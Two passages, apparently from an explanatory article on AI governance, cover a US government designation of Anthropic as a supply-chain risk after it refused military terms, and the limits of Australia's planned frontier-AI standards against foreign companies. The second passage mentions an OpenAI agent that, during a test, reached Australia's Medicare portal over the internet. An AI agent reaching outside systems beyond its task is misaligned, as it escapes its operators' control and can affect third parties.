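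Governments can also use such powers to punish companies for the wrong reasons, which can deter companies from keeping safety rules. In the laboratory, some authorities punished people who had contributed more than the authorities themselves had. After Anthropic refused the military's terms, the US government labelled it a risk to the defence supply chain, a measure normally aimed at foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued, and in March 2026 a federal judge temporarily blocked the government's action.

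Australia's planned standards would apply to frontier companies that want to operate in the country. But the agent reached the Medicare portal over the internet from a test OpenAI was running for its own purposes, and it could have done so even if OpenAI had no Australian customers. To punish a company with no staff, property or sales in Australia, the government would need help from a country where the company had some.
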